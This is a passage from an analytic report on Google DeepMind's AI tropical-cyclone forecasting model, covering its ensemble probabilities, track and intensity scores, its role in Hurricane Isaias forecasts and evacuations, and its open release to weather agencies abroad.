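Running more scenarios cannot correct a model whose odds are wrong. If the true risk is 5% and the model's odds are 1%, a thousand scenarios will give an estimate close to 1%. Adding scenarios also barely improves the ensemble average. If the real storm behaves like one more scenario, the average's typical error is proportional to √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of scenarios, so it falls by only about 1% between 50 scenarios and 1,000. Scores for GDMI, the ensemble average, are therefore a poor guide to whether the larger ensemble was worth having.

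The model's scenarios are used mainly to make maps. For each place, software calculates the share of scenarios with winds above a chosen speed, which gives a local probability of tropical-storm or hurricane-force winds. Television forecasters have published simpler maps showing the chance that a storm's centre will pass nearby. The map in Local 10's *Atlantic looks to break its silence this week* (2026) counts storms passing within about 125 miles, while the one in Local 10's *Models turn cold on development odds for invest 96L this week* (2026) counts those within about 75. When the possible tracks are widely scattered, the first distance gives a probability about two-thirds higher than the second from the same scenarios. A reader who compared the two maps without checking the captions could mistake this difference for a change in the forecast.

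By 10 September, Weather Lab was also showing cyclone tracks from a newer model, WeatherNext 3. Its experimental ensemble had 64 members, so an outcome with a 1% chance would appear in none of them about half the time. The 1,000-member ensemble remains more useful for rare dangers, even if each WeatherNext 3 scenario is better.

### Track and intensity scores

James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, compiled preliminary scores up to 6 September for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that GDMI had lower track errors than all other publicly available guidance in the comparison, which excluded both of ECMWF's models. GDMI also beat the official forecast at most lead times. The gap was widest at four and five days, and its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official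 ones.

This is a better long-range result than in the Atlantic in 2025, when the official forecast was slightly ahead at five days. It is closer to GDMI's 22% lead in the eastern Pacific that year, and the mix of storms probably explains much of the similarity. The Atlantic's first hurricane of 2026 did not arrive until 7 October, the latest date in the satellite era, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Franklin's September figures therefore include no Atlantic hurricanes. Lowry does not say how many forecasts were averaged, so it is hard to judge how much a few long-lived Pacific storms affected the results.

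Google's model (GDMI) predicted intensity about as accurately as the official National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast, but did not clearly beat it. The HCCA consensus had the best intensity record. Google's model compared well with HAFS, which needs far more computing power. A planner in 2026 could therefore expect GDMI to predict a storm's position more accurately than NHC, on average, but not its winds.

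Lowry (2026) published Franklin's later figures on 16 October in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. In those figures, GDMI's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. NHC published its final scores for 2025 at the end of March 2026, so it will probably publish those for the whole 2026 season in spring 2027.

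Google may soon have a closer competitor. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but greatly underestimated storm strength. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms. So far the correction applies only to the model's single run, not to the ensemble, which forecasters find more useful.

By the second season, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) were routinely using the Google model for minor storms as well as dangerous ones. In August, as Iselle moved across the eastern Pacific, the NHC put its forecast track very close to those of HCCA, a consensus of several models, and GDMI, the Google model. On August 25, as the storm weakened, the forecaster moved the forecast track south, closest to the Google model's average track.

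### Isaias: two groups of models, two coastlines

Before Isaias formed, physics-based models favoured a weak, slow storm that would come ashore in Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models favoured a stronger, faster one bound for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Google's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

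Isaias formed off eastern Mexico and was a tropical storm by the time Associated Press' *Tropical Storm Isaias forms, is forecast to become a hurricane* (2026) reported on it on the morning of Wednesday 7 October. The numbering of NHC's discussions implies that the first came out on Tuesday afternoon, about 76 hours before landfall. NHC therefore issued no official track forecast five days before landfall, when GDMI's large lead at that range could have helped. When a storm forms this close to the coast, extra days of warning have to come from predicting its formation, which the *Nature* paper did not test directly.

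The table gives times in Destin, which is on Central time. Landfall was at about 8:30 p.m. on Friday 9 October.

| Local time | Full hours before landfall | NHC forecast or warning | Local decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 7 Oct, 10 a.m. | 58 | Track moved east, but still west of GDMI and HCCA; first coastal watches | |
| Wed 7 Oct, 5 p.m. | 51 | Hurricane watch from Mississippi to Indian Pass, Florida | Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, declares an emergency |
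| Wed 7 Oct, 10 p.m. | 46 | GDMI and HCCA get more weight; warnings begin by this time | |
| Thu 8 Oct, 4 a.m. | 40 | Peak of 110 mph, landfall late on Friday | |
| Thu 8 Oct, afternoon | 26 to 32 | Hurricane and storm surge warnings in force | Okaloosa's compulsory evacuation takes effect |
| Fri 9 Oct, morning | 9 or more | Category 3 | Evacuation orders in seven Florida counties |

On Wednesday morning NHC's forecasters moved the track only partway towards the AI models. But they issued wind and storm surge watches partly because the models with tracks farther east forecast a stronger and faster storm, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). This is clearer evidence that AI models influenced an official message than anything published about Melissa, although HCCA also forecast a track farther east. Gallinaro (2026) reported that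 day in *Tropical Storm Isaias predicted to avoid Louisiana* that Louisiana already looked likely to escape the storm.

That night an aircraft instrument measured winds strong enough to make Isaias a hurricane. At 4 a.m. on Thursday Philippe Papin, who had written several of the main Melissa forecasts, explained the track forecast in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026). High pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward, and a trough of low pressure was deepening over Texas. Papin expected the two to turn the storm northeast and then north. The physics-based models still forecast a track further west than the AI models did. Papin kept his track close to GDMI and HCCA, NHC's "best performing track guidance this year".

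A straight line between Papin's last forecast position over the Gulf and the first one inland meets the coast near Orange Beach, Alabama, about 65 miles west of Destin. That was an ordinary error for a forecast 40 hours ahead, since NHC's average Atlantic error two days ahead was 53 nautical miles (61 miles) in 2025. The timing was excellent, with the forecast arrival only about an hour late. Isaias peaked at 120 mph, 10 mph above Papin's forecast, and came ashore with winds of 105 mph.

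The 65 miles mattered less than they might have because the hurricane warning covered roughly 200 miles of coast, from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the eastern edge of Bay County in Florida, and Destin was well inside it. If forecasters had followed the physics-based models towards Louisiana, the Panhandle could have been at the edge of the warning or outside it.

### How the models scored on Isaias

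HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, compared the ensembles after the storm, and Lowry published the results. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which works like the measure Google used in training but uses distances between storm positions instead of differences in wind speed. If fifty scenarios all put the storm at the same point, 150 miles too far west, they score 150. Scenarios scattered just as far from the true position on all sides get a lower, better score, because the formula subtracts half the average distance between them. The "fair" version removes the advantage a large ensemble would otherwise have.

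All the current versions of Google's model ranked first, with about equal scores. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US Weather Service came next, and the two centres' physics-based ensembles came last, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late.

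HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is a co-author of Google's *Nature* paper and led the introduction of AI models at NHC before leaving to start the company in June. The scores are preliminary, but the finding on the physics-based models agrees with Papin's account of the guidance during the storm. Google's model did less well at predicting the intensity of Isaias. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that the centre's blended forecast was better.

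For Isaias, the better models forecast landfall a day earlier than the other models did, so anyone who switched to them had less time to prepare than they had thought. The phrase "an extra day of warning" is therefore misleading for this storm. A county that trusted the forecast of a later landfall might have planned to finish its evacuation on Saturday, after the hurricane had passed. In Jamaica, by contrast, forecasts of an early arrival had been wrong, and people had more time than expected.

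One storm isn't enough to show which model is best. Even Google DeepMind warned against reading too much into its model's success with Melissa, KION reports. But the Isaias result is consistent with the season's other scores, at least for track.

### When the counties moved people

Okaloosa's officials worked from NHC's maps. According to Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026), the county began giving out sandbags an hour before it declared the emergency on Wednesday. Its two shelters were due to open at 6 p.m. on Thursday. Patrick Maddox, the county's director of public safety, expected Isaias to weaken to Category 1 before landfall, but the county prepared for a direct hit at Category 2. Isaias did hit the county directly as a Category 2 hurricane.

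The county expected tropical-storm-force winds by midday on Friday. NHC issued its first watches about 50 hours before then and its warnings about 38 hours before, close to the usual 48 and 36. The model had correctly forecast landfall three days ahead, which helped forecasters put the watches and warnings in the right place but did not lengthen the official notice.

Okaloosa's evacuation order for Zones A and B took effect on Thursday afternoon, 18 to 24 hours before the expected winds. It covered Okaloosa Island and parts of Destin, Fort Walton Beach, Mary Esther and Niceville, according to WFLA Orlando's *Evacuations and Shelters Open Across Northwest Florida as Isaias Approaches* (2026). The county also asked all visitors to leave. Neighbouring Walton County ordered people out of Zones A to C, mainly because of a possible storm surge of up to seven feet. Further east, Franklin County's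 order included barrier islands, mobile homes and caravan parks.

On Thursday, Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, ordered visitors to leave Baldwin County, including Gulf Shores and Orange Beach (ABC News, *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties*, 2026). Papin's track met the coast almost exactly there. The Google model's track was further east, which might have made the order look less urgent, but there was still enough uncertainty to justify it.

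In Navarre Beach, some homeowners obeyed the order and others said they were "hunkering down", according to WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026). Some people had also stayed in Port Royal before Melissa. On Friday, Eric Gilmore, public safety director of Escambia County, warned, "Your time for prep is coming to an end very fast."

### What emergency managers see of the Google model

American emergency managers mostly use the Google model indirectly, because it influences the NHC track forecast they receive through local Weather Service offices and NHC's call with FEMA and the affected states. County officials use these forecasts to decide which zones to evacuate. In their statements about Isaias, Ivey, Maddox, Gilmore and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, mentioned wind, surge, power cuts and evacuation, but not the AI model. There is no public sign that FEMA or any county based an order on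 it directly.

Anyone can use Weather Lab directly, though, and television forecasters republish its output. Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September, shows why Google's advice to rely on official forecasts matters. GDMI finished with much lower track errors than any rival, but its early forecasts shifted far more than NHC's did. In the last three days, the forecast track moved well to the east, and the westernmost islands faced a possible direct hit. An official on Kauaʻi who checked only the Google map could have stopped and restarted preparations more than once, even though the map came from the most accurate model.

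Early maps can also prompt preparations too soon. On 10 August, Google's ensemble gave a 30–40% chance that a disturbance in the Atlantic would develop that week. Later that month, its odds for another disturbance, near the Bahamas, fell from one day to the next. Such changes are normal in a probability forecast, but an emergency manager who announces preparations at the first high probability will often have to call them off, and people may pay less attention the next time.

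The map also omits storm surge, which was the reason for most of the Florida evacuation orders and is the main basis for the state's evacuation zones. Surge depends on the shape of the coast and the depth of the water offshore as well as the track of the storm's centre and the wind around it. On the morning Papin put the storm's path near Alabama, NHC's surge warning reached from the mouth of the Mississippi to Steinhatchee, far down Florida's Gulf coast. An emergency manager in Franklin County who looked only at the most likely landfall would have missed the reason to evacuate the barrier islands.

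The large ensemble could eventually help most with forecasting hazards such as storm surge. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that fast AI models may soon produce thousands of possible outcomes, which could be used to estimate the uncertainty in a storm's hazards as well as its track. If NHC ran a surge model on many of them, a county could learn the probability of six feet of water on a particular road.

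### Why forecasters want to stay in charge

Forecasters are uneasy about a model they cannot explain. Lowry calls AI models a "black box" because nobody knows why a given forecast turns out right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". The practical danger is a storm unlike those the model was trained on. A forecaster who knows why a physics-based model has turned a storm north can check whether the trough that caused the turn is really there. With an AI model, the forecaster can check the predicted weather but not the steps that led to it.

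In NHC's Isaias discussion, Papin gave a physical reason for the storm's turn, which both groups of models predicted, but cited only the good record of GDMI and HCCA that year as a reason to prefer the eastern tracks. A good record is a sound reason to trust a forecast in ordinary conditions, but it is weakest in the kind of unusual storm that worries McNoldy.

Brennan's main argument is that the official forecast is steady. Lowry adds that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep it that way. Brennan also says that forecasters turn the storm forecast into a forecast of hazards, which are what the public should watch.

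Steadiness alone is not a strong case for using a human forecaster, because software could produce a smooth track by averaging a model's last few runs. It is harder to decide whether a jump in the track is noise or reflects new information about the storm. Forecasters have evidence for that decision which Google's model receives late or not at all, such as an aircraft report that the storm's centre has re-formed 40 miles away.

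### The case for following the model more closely

NHC's own results, however, suggest that caution is making its track forecasts less accurate. GDMI has been more accurate than the official track forecast at most lead times for two seasons. With Isaias, the forecasters moved their track in steps towards the models that put the storm farther east, and 40 hours before landfall it was still too far west. With Lowell, the Google model's track jumped around but was still more accurate on average.

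Brennan's answer is that every storm is different and a blend of the best models is safer. Whether that is true depends on how much better the best model is, and on whether the others make the same mistakes. Suppose that GDMI has a typical error of 70 miles and the rest of the guidance has one of 100. The correlation between their errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The weight on GDMI that gives the smallest error is then

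weight = (100² − r × 70 × 100) / (70² + 100² − 2r × 70 × 100)

where r is the correlation. These are the results for three invented cases:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on GDMI | Error with equal weights | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 69 miles | 65 miles |
| 0.5 | 82% | 74 miles | 68 miles |
| 0.7 | 100% | 79 miles | 70 miles |

GDMI alone would be off by 70 miles. If its errors are only weakly correlated with those of the other models, blending the forecasts helps, and even a 50-50 blend is no worse than GDMI alone. At a correlation of 0.5, a 50-50 blend is worse than GDMI alone, though giving the other models a small weight still helps a little. At 0.7, the other models add nothing. AI and physics-based models make different errors, which is a reason to blend them, but nobody has published the correlation, and it probably changes with lead time.

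HCCA already weights its inputs by past performance, so NHC does not have to choose between one model and an unweighted average. In 2026 HCCA was better than GDMI for intensity but worse for track at four and five days. The obvious change would be to give GDMI more weight in the long-range track, where forecasters have trailed it most, and to leave the intensity weights largely unchanged. Forecasters would still need the authority to overrule GDMI, as they did when it forecast that Melissa would turn towards Hispaniola.

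Any such weight would need frequent revision. Lowry says that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while physics-based models change once a year at best. Brennan's team regularly sends Google feedback to help with these updates. A forecaster may therefore have learned a model's tendencies from a version that is no longer in use. By the time NHC publishes its scores for 2026, the experimental ensemble that appeared in September may already have replaced the version that was scored.

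## Use by other countries' weather agencies

Google DeepMind released the code and trained parameters of WeatherNext Cyclones on 6 August 2026. Any weather agency can now run the model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep using a version it has tested even after Google switches to a newer one.

### The released versions

Google DeepMind released WeatherNext Cyclones, which ran during the 2025 hurricane season, together with WeatherNext 2, a later update, and WeatherNext 2-mini, a small version that runs in a free online notebook. WeatherNext 2 has the same design as WeatherNext Cyclones but also predicts wind 100 metres above the ground. Google recommends WeatherNext 2 for new projects, but an agency mainly interested in cyclones may prefer WeatherNext Cyclones because the results in *Nature* are for that model. The newest model, WeatherNext 3, is not on Google's list of open models.

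*WeatherNext Cyclones*, the developer kashif's guide to an unofficial copy of the model, describes three sets of parameters, trained on data up to the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Fiji's weather service, for example, could test the model in its own waters by running the 2023 set on the South Pacific storms of 2024.

Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and the other materials under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. Both licences allow commercial use, and Google offers no warranty. Google released the weights of an earlier model, GraphCast, under a non-commercial licence, according to Hugging Face's *DeepMind GraphCast*. The change matters to agencies that sell forecasts to airlines or get their AI guidance through a company.

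### What an agency needs to run the model

The full model needs ECMWF's analysis of the current weather, and its tracking program needs the current positions of storms. Google's live version takes these positions from a US data feed called TCVitals.

Each scenario needs about 50 GB of memory, more than most graphics cards have. An agency with one of Google's AI chips could produce 50 scenarios in under an hour, but 1,000 would take about 17 hours. Google uses 256 chips to produce that many. An ordinary processor is too slow for live use. In kashif's test, computing six hours of a forecast took 96 seconds. At that rate, a 15-day scenario would take 96 minutes, and 50 scenarios would take more than three days.

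An agency also needs staff who can check the results. *Activity Report 2025* (2025), from the Typhoon Committee, an intergovernmental body for the western Pacific, compares 19 sets of AI forecasts for the typhoons of 2024. Some agencies ran the same model from the same starting data but got substantially different results. The committee's experts point to differences in how agencies prepared the data and located the storms. An agency that downloads WeatherNext Cyclones therefore cannot assume its copy will match Google's scores.

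The small version is much easier to run:

| | Full model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 28 km | 111 km |
| Separately trained networks | 4 | 1 |
| Time for one 15-day scenario | About 1 minute on a TPU v5p chip | 20 to 25 seconds on an older TPU v4 chip |
| Main purpose | Live forecasting and research | Demonstration and quick experiments |

Alet and colleagues warn that the small version, WeatherNext Cyclones Mini, "does not reflect the skill" of the full model, but in their tests it mostly had smaller errors than earlier models. Its scenarios were too widely spread in the first days of a forecast, which made its estimates of the odds of rapid intensification less reliable. It would be more useful for training, or for a second opinion on a storm's track, than for warning about a storm that may strengthen overnight.

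Agencies can also apply to Google for finished WeatherNext 2 forecasts, with 64 scenarios every six hours, instead of running the model themselves. The listed data include ordinary weather maps but not the storm maps that WeatherNext Cyclones uses to estimate wind speed, so Weather Lab is the better source for storm strength.

### Which agencies use it

Forecasters at the UK Met Office used the model's live forecasts in the 2025 season, according to a paper by Alet and colleagues. Two of its authors, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, work at the Met Office, so the claim does not come from Google alone. It does not establish how much the model changed the Met Office's own forecasts.

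In November 2025, the Japanese forecasting firm Weathernews (2025) announced that it would supply Google's AI weather model to PAGASA, the Philippines' national weather agency. Later that month, the Daily Tribune (2025) reported that forecasters at both organisations had access to the model. The arrangement covers Google's flood model as well as its cyclone model, according to Manila Bulletin's *Google's AI models are helping forecast extreme weather in the Philippines* (2025).

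In the Typhoon Committee's report, PAGASA says that it runs GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and that its forecasters see AI tracks from neighbouring agencies in the portal where they prepare official typhoon forecasts. PAGASA does not mention WeatherNext Cyclones, perhaps because it wrote its account before the November announcement. The Philippines' access to the model is therefore documented, but there is no evidence yet of routine use in official forecasts.

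Weathernews tested Google's model and reported in a December summary that the model's track errors in 2025 were 40% lower than those of "conventional benchmarks" and its intensity errors 20% lower (Weathernews, 2025). However, the company has used ECMWF's AI model for its official typhoon tracks since August 2025.

Other members of the Typhoon Committee also describe their work with AI models, and none lists WeatherNext Cyclones:

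| Weather agency | AI models for typhoons in 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Six in live trials, including GraphCast | Several contribute to official track forecasts |
| South Korea | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet | Forecasters see them beside physics-based models |
| Mainland China | FengQing, GraphCast and others | Reference for forecasters |
| Macao | ECMWF's AIFS, Pangu-Weather | AIFS for reference, Pangu-Weather in trial |
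| Japan | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, AIFS | Research |
| Malaysia | Tracks from other agencies | Forecasters receive them; detailed checks planned |

South Korea was also adding GenCast, Google's previous AI ensemble. In June 2026, Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that Hong Kong and mainland China had installed a Chinese AI model to predict rapid intensification. These agencies can choose from several alternatives to Google's cyclone model.

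The committee's report has no sections on Vietnam, Taiwan or Indonesia. Vietnam sent experts to a 2024 workshop on AI cyclone forecasting, which suggests interest but doesn't show that its forecasters use the model. Weather Lab is open to anyone, so forecasters in all three places may consult the model without having published an account of it. Caribbean services may do the same. In Jamaica, the public documents on Melissa show the model's influence only through NHC.

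### Storms in other oceans

Most AI models predicted the track of Typhoon Danas, in the western Pacific in July 2025, earlier than physics-based models did. On 30 June, before the storm had formed, AI models predicted that it would enter the South China Sea but showed it heading towards the wrong part of the Chinese coast. By 1 July most of them predicted its right-angle turn towards Taiwan. The physics-based models began to agree with the actual track on 2 and 3 July.

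Over the 2024 typhoon season, the best AI models had smaller track errors than official forecasts, and their lead grew with time. But they forecast winds that were much too weak, a common problem with AI models. China's weather service has trained a correction that cuts its AI models' intensity errors by 40%. WeatherNext Cyclones could help most with intensity forecasts, because it learned storm strength directly.

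The evidence for WeatherNext Cyclones' intensity forecasts is weaker outside the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, because HAFS runs only in those two regions. Elsewhere, Alet and colleagues' map of intensity errors compares the model with ECMWF's ensemble, which is weak at forecasting storm strength. WeatherNext Cyclones consistently improves on that ensemble, which is encouraging but does not establish that it would beat a good regional model near Japan or Australia.

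The model predicts wind speed by the US definition, the highest one-minute average, while the Philippines, Japan and many other countries use ten-minute averages, which are typically about a tenth lower. Agencies in those countries must convert the forecast before comparing it with their own warning levels. For example, if an agency issues its top warning at a ten-minute wind of 100 knots, a forecast of 105 knots from Google's model is below that threshold, because it corresponds to a ten-minute wind of only about 95 knots.

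Alet and colleagues trained the network on a second wind measure, built from Chinese, Indian, Australian and Réunion records that they had converted to the US scale with a separate formula for each agency. They did not evaluate the network's forecasts of this measure. An agency that wants ten-minute winds will have to convert the forecasts itself and test the conversion.

Records of storm structure are weaker still. They include the radius of maximum wind, the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds, which helps forecasters anticipate storm surge. A referee in the *Peer Review File* warned that these records are less reliable outside the Atlantic and before 2021, when NHC began checking its Atlantic figures after each season. The model predicts this radius, but Alet and colleagues published no scores for it because there were too few observations.

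### Dependence on ECMWF and public observations

An agency that runs the model locally still depends on ECMWF. The last stages of training used ECMWF's operational analyses, and kashif notes that the model is meant to start from them. Evidence from other AI models suggests that the choice of starting analysis matters. In the Typhoon Committee's comparison of 19 forecasts, the five with consistently small track errors had all started from ECMWF's analysis, while nine of the other 14 had not. South Korea ran GraphCast from ECMWF's analysis and from two others, and only the run from ECMWF's analysis was among the five.

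Japanese researchers found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks well even when they started it from Japan's own analysis. An agency could try the same with WeatherNext Cyclones, but would need to run its own tests before trusting the results.

ECMWF's analysis depends on satellites, weather balloons and other observations, most of which governments pay for. Public agencies also reconstruct each storm for the archive used to train the model. If governments cut observations because a free model forecasts so well, that model's forecasts will get worse. One referee, concerned about "the current defunding of some of the public weather enterprise", pressed the team to discuss the model's limits so that readers would not think cyclone forecasting was a solved problem.

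### Rain, floods and storm surge

WeatherNext Cyclones predicts rainfall in six-hour totals on a 28 km grid. Jamaica is about eight grid squares long and at most three wide, so the model cannot distinguish heavy rain on a hillside from lighter rain in the valley next to it. Japan's weather agency has found that current AI models predict where rain will fall fairly well but underestimate the amount. The *Nature* referee also listed rainfall as a subject that needs more work.

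To predict floods, an agency has to feed the rainfall forecast into a model of its rivers, and it needs a separate model for storm surge. Macao runs conventional surge models and is testing a machine-learning one that estimates local water levels from wind and air pressure. These models need local measurements, which Google does not provide.

The Hong Kong Observatory predicts a storm's wind by feeding AI forecasts of the large-scale weather into a fine-grid, physics-based regional model. In case studies, this combination captured the rapid intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024 with only small short-term errors. An agency with enough computing power could try the same with Google's model.

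### What direct access would add

Jamaica's Meteorological Service already receives forecasts from NHC, whose forecasters weigh the Google model against aircraft reports and other guidance. If the service used the model directly, it would mostly see the same runs NHC forecasters had already seen, including bad ones such as the run that showed Melissa turning towards Hispaniola.

The individual scenarios could be more useful, because planners could use them to answer questions that matter only in Jamaica. Suppose relief agencies want to keep supplies in both Black River and Montego Bay. Hurricane-force winds reach Black River in 300 of 1,000 scenarios and Montego Bay in 250, so the separate risks are 30% and 25%. If the winds reach both towns in 200 scenarios, the risk to both stores is 20%. If they reach both in only 20, the risk is 2%, and dividing the supplies gives much better protection.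 Planners need the full set of scenarios for this calculation, but Google could supply it, so the Service would not have to run the model.

Weather agencies with less support than NHC could gain more from the model. One referee called its global coverage a substantial advantage over HAFS and said no existing global product was equivalent for rapid intensification. A small weather service in the South Pacific or Indian Ocean could get odds of rapid strengthening and estimates of storm size that it might not get elsewhere. It would also have fewer other forecasts to help it catch the model's mistakes.

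Running a model locally could also help Malaysia's weather service, which wants to study AI forecasts of weak, unnamed storms near the equator. The Typhoon Committee's data portal holds AI tracks only for named storms, and the committee's rules limit the shared tracks to research, although PAGASA already uses them as a reference in its operations. An agency with its own copy of WeatherNext Cyclones would avoid both restrictions, but it would still have to check how well the model forecasts such weak storms.

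### Wide access and conflicting forecasts

Before the release, a referee worried that only NHC and Google DeepMind would have the code, which would hold back regional centres elsewhere. Scientists in those centres can now test the model on their own storms and retrain it with better local records. They also don't have to rely on a website that Google could change or close.

Broadcasters, companies and hobbyists have the same freedom, and some will publish maps that contradict the official forecast. Even two sites that run the same model from the same starting data can disagree, because each run draws different random numbers. If the model's true probability for an event is p and a site runs n independent scenarios, the typical sampling error is

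error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a town with a 10% chance of hurricane-force winds, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points with 50 scenarios and about 1 point with 1,000. With 50 scenarios, one site could easily show 6% and another 14%, and residents might think the experts disagreed about the storm.

Google's licence requires people who reuse the model to credit Google but does not require them to show the official forecast. Agencies will therefore have to explain why their forecast differs from a map people have seen online.

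The benefits of the release probably outweigh this risk, since Weather Lab had already made conflicting maps possible. Hong Kong's observatory publishes forecasts from several AI models on its website, so people there can get them from the agency that issues the warnings.
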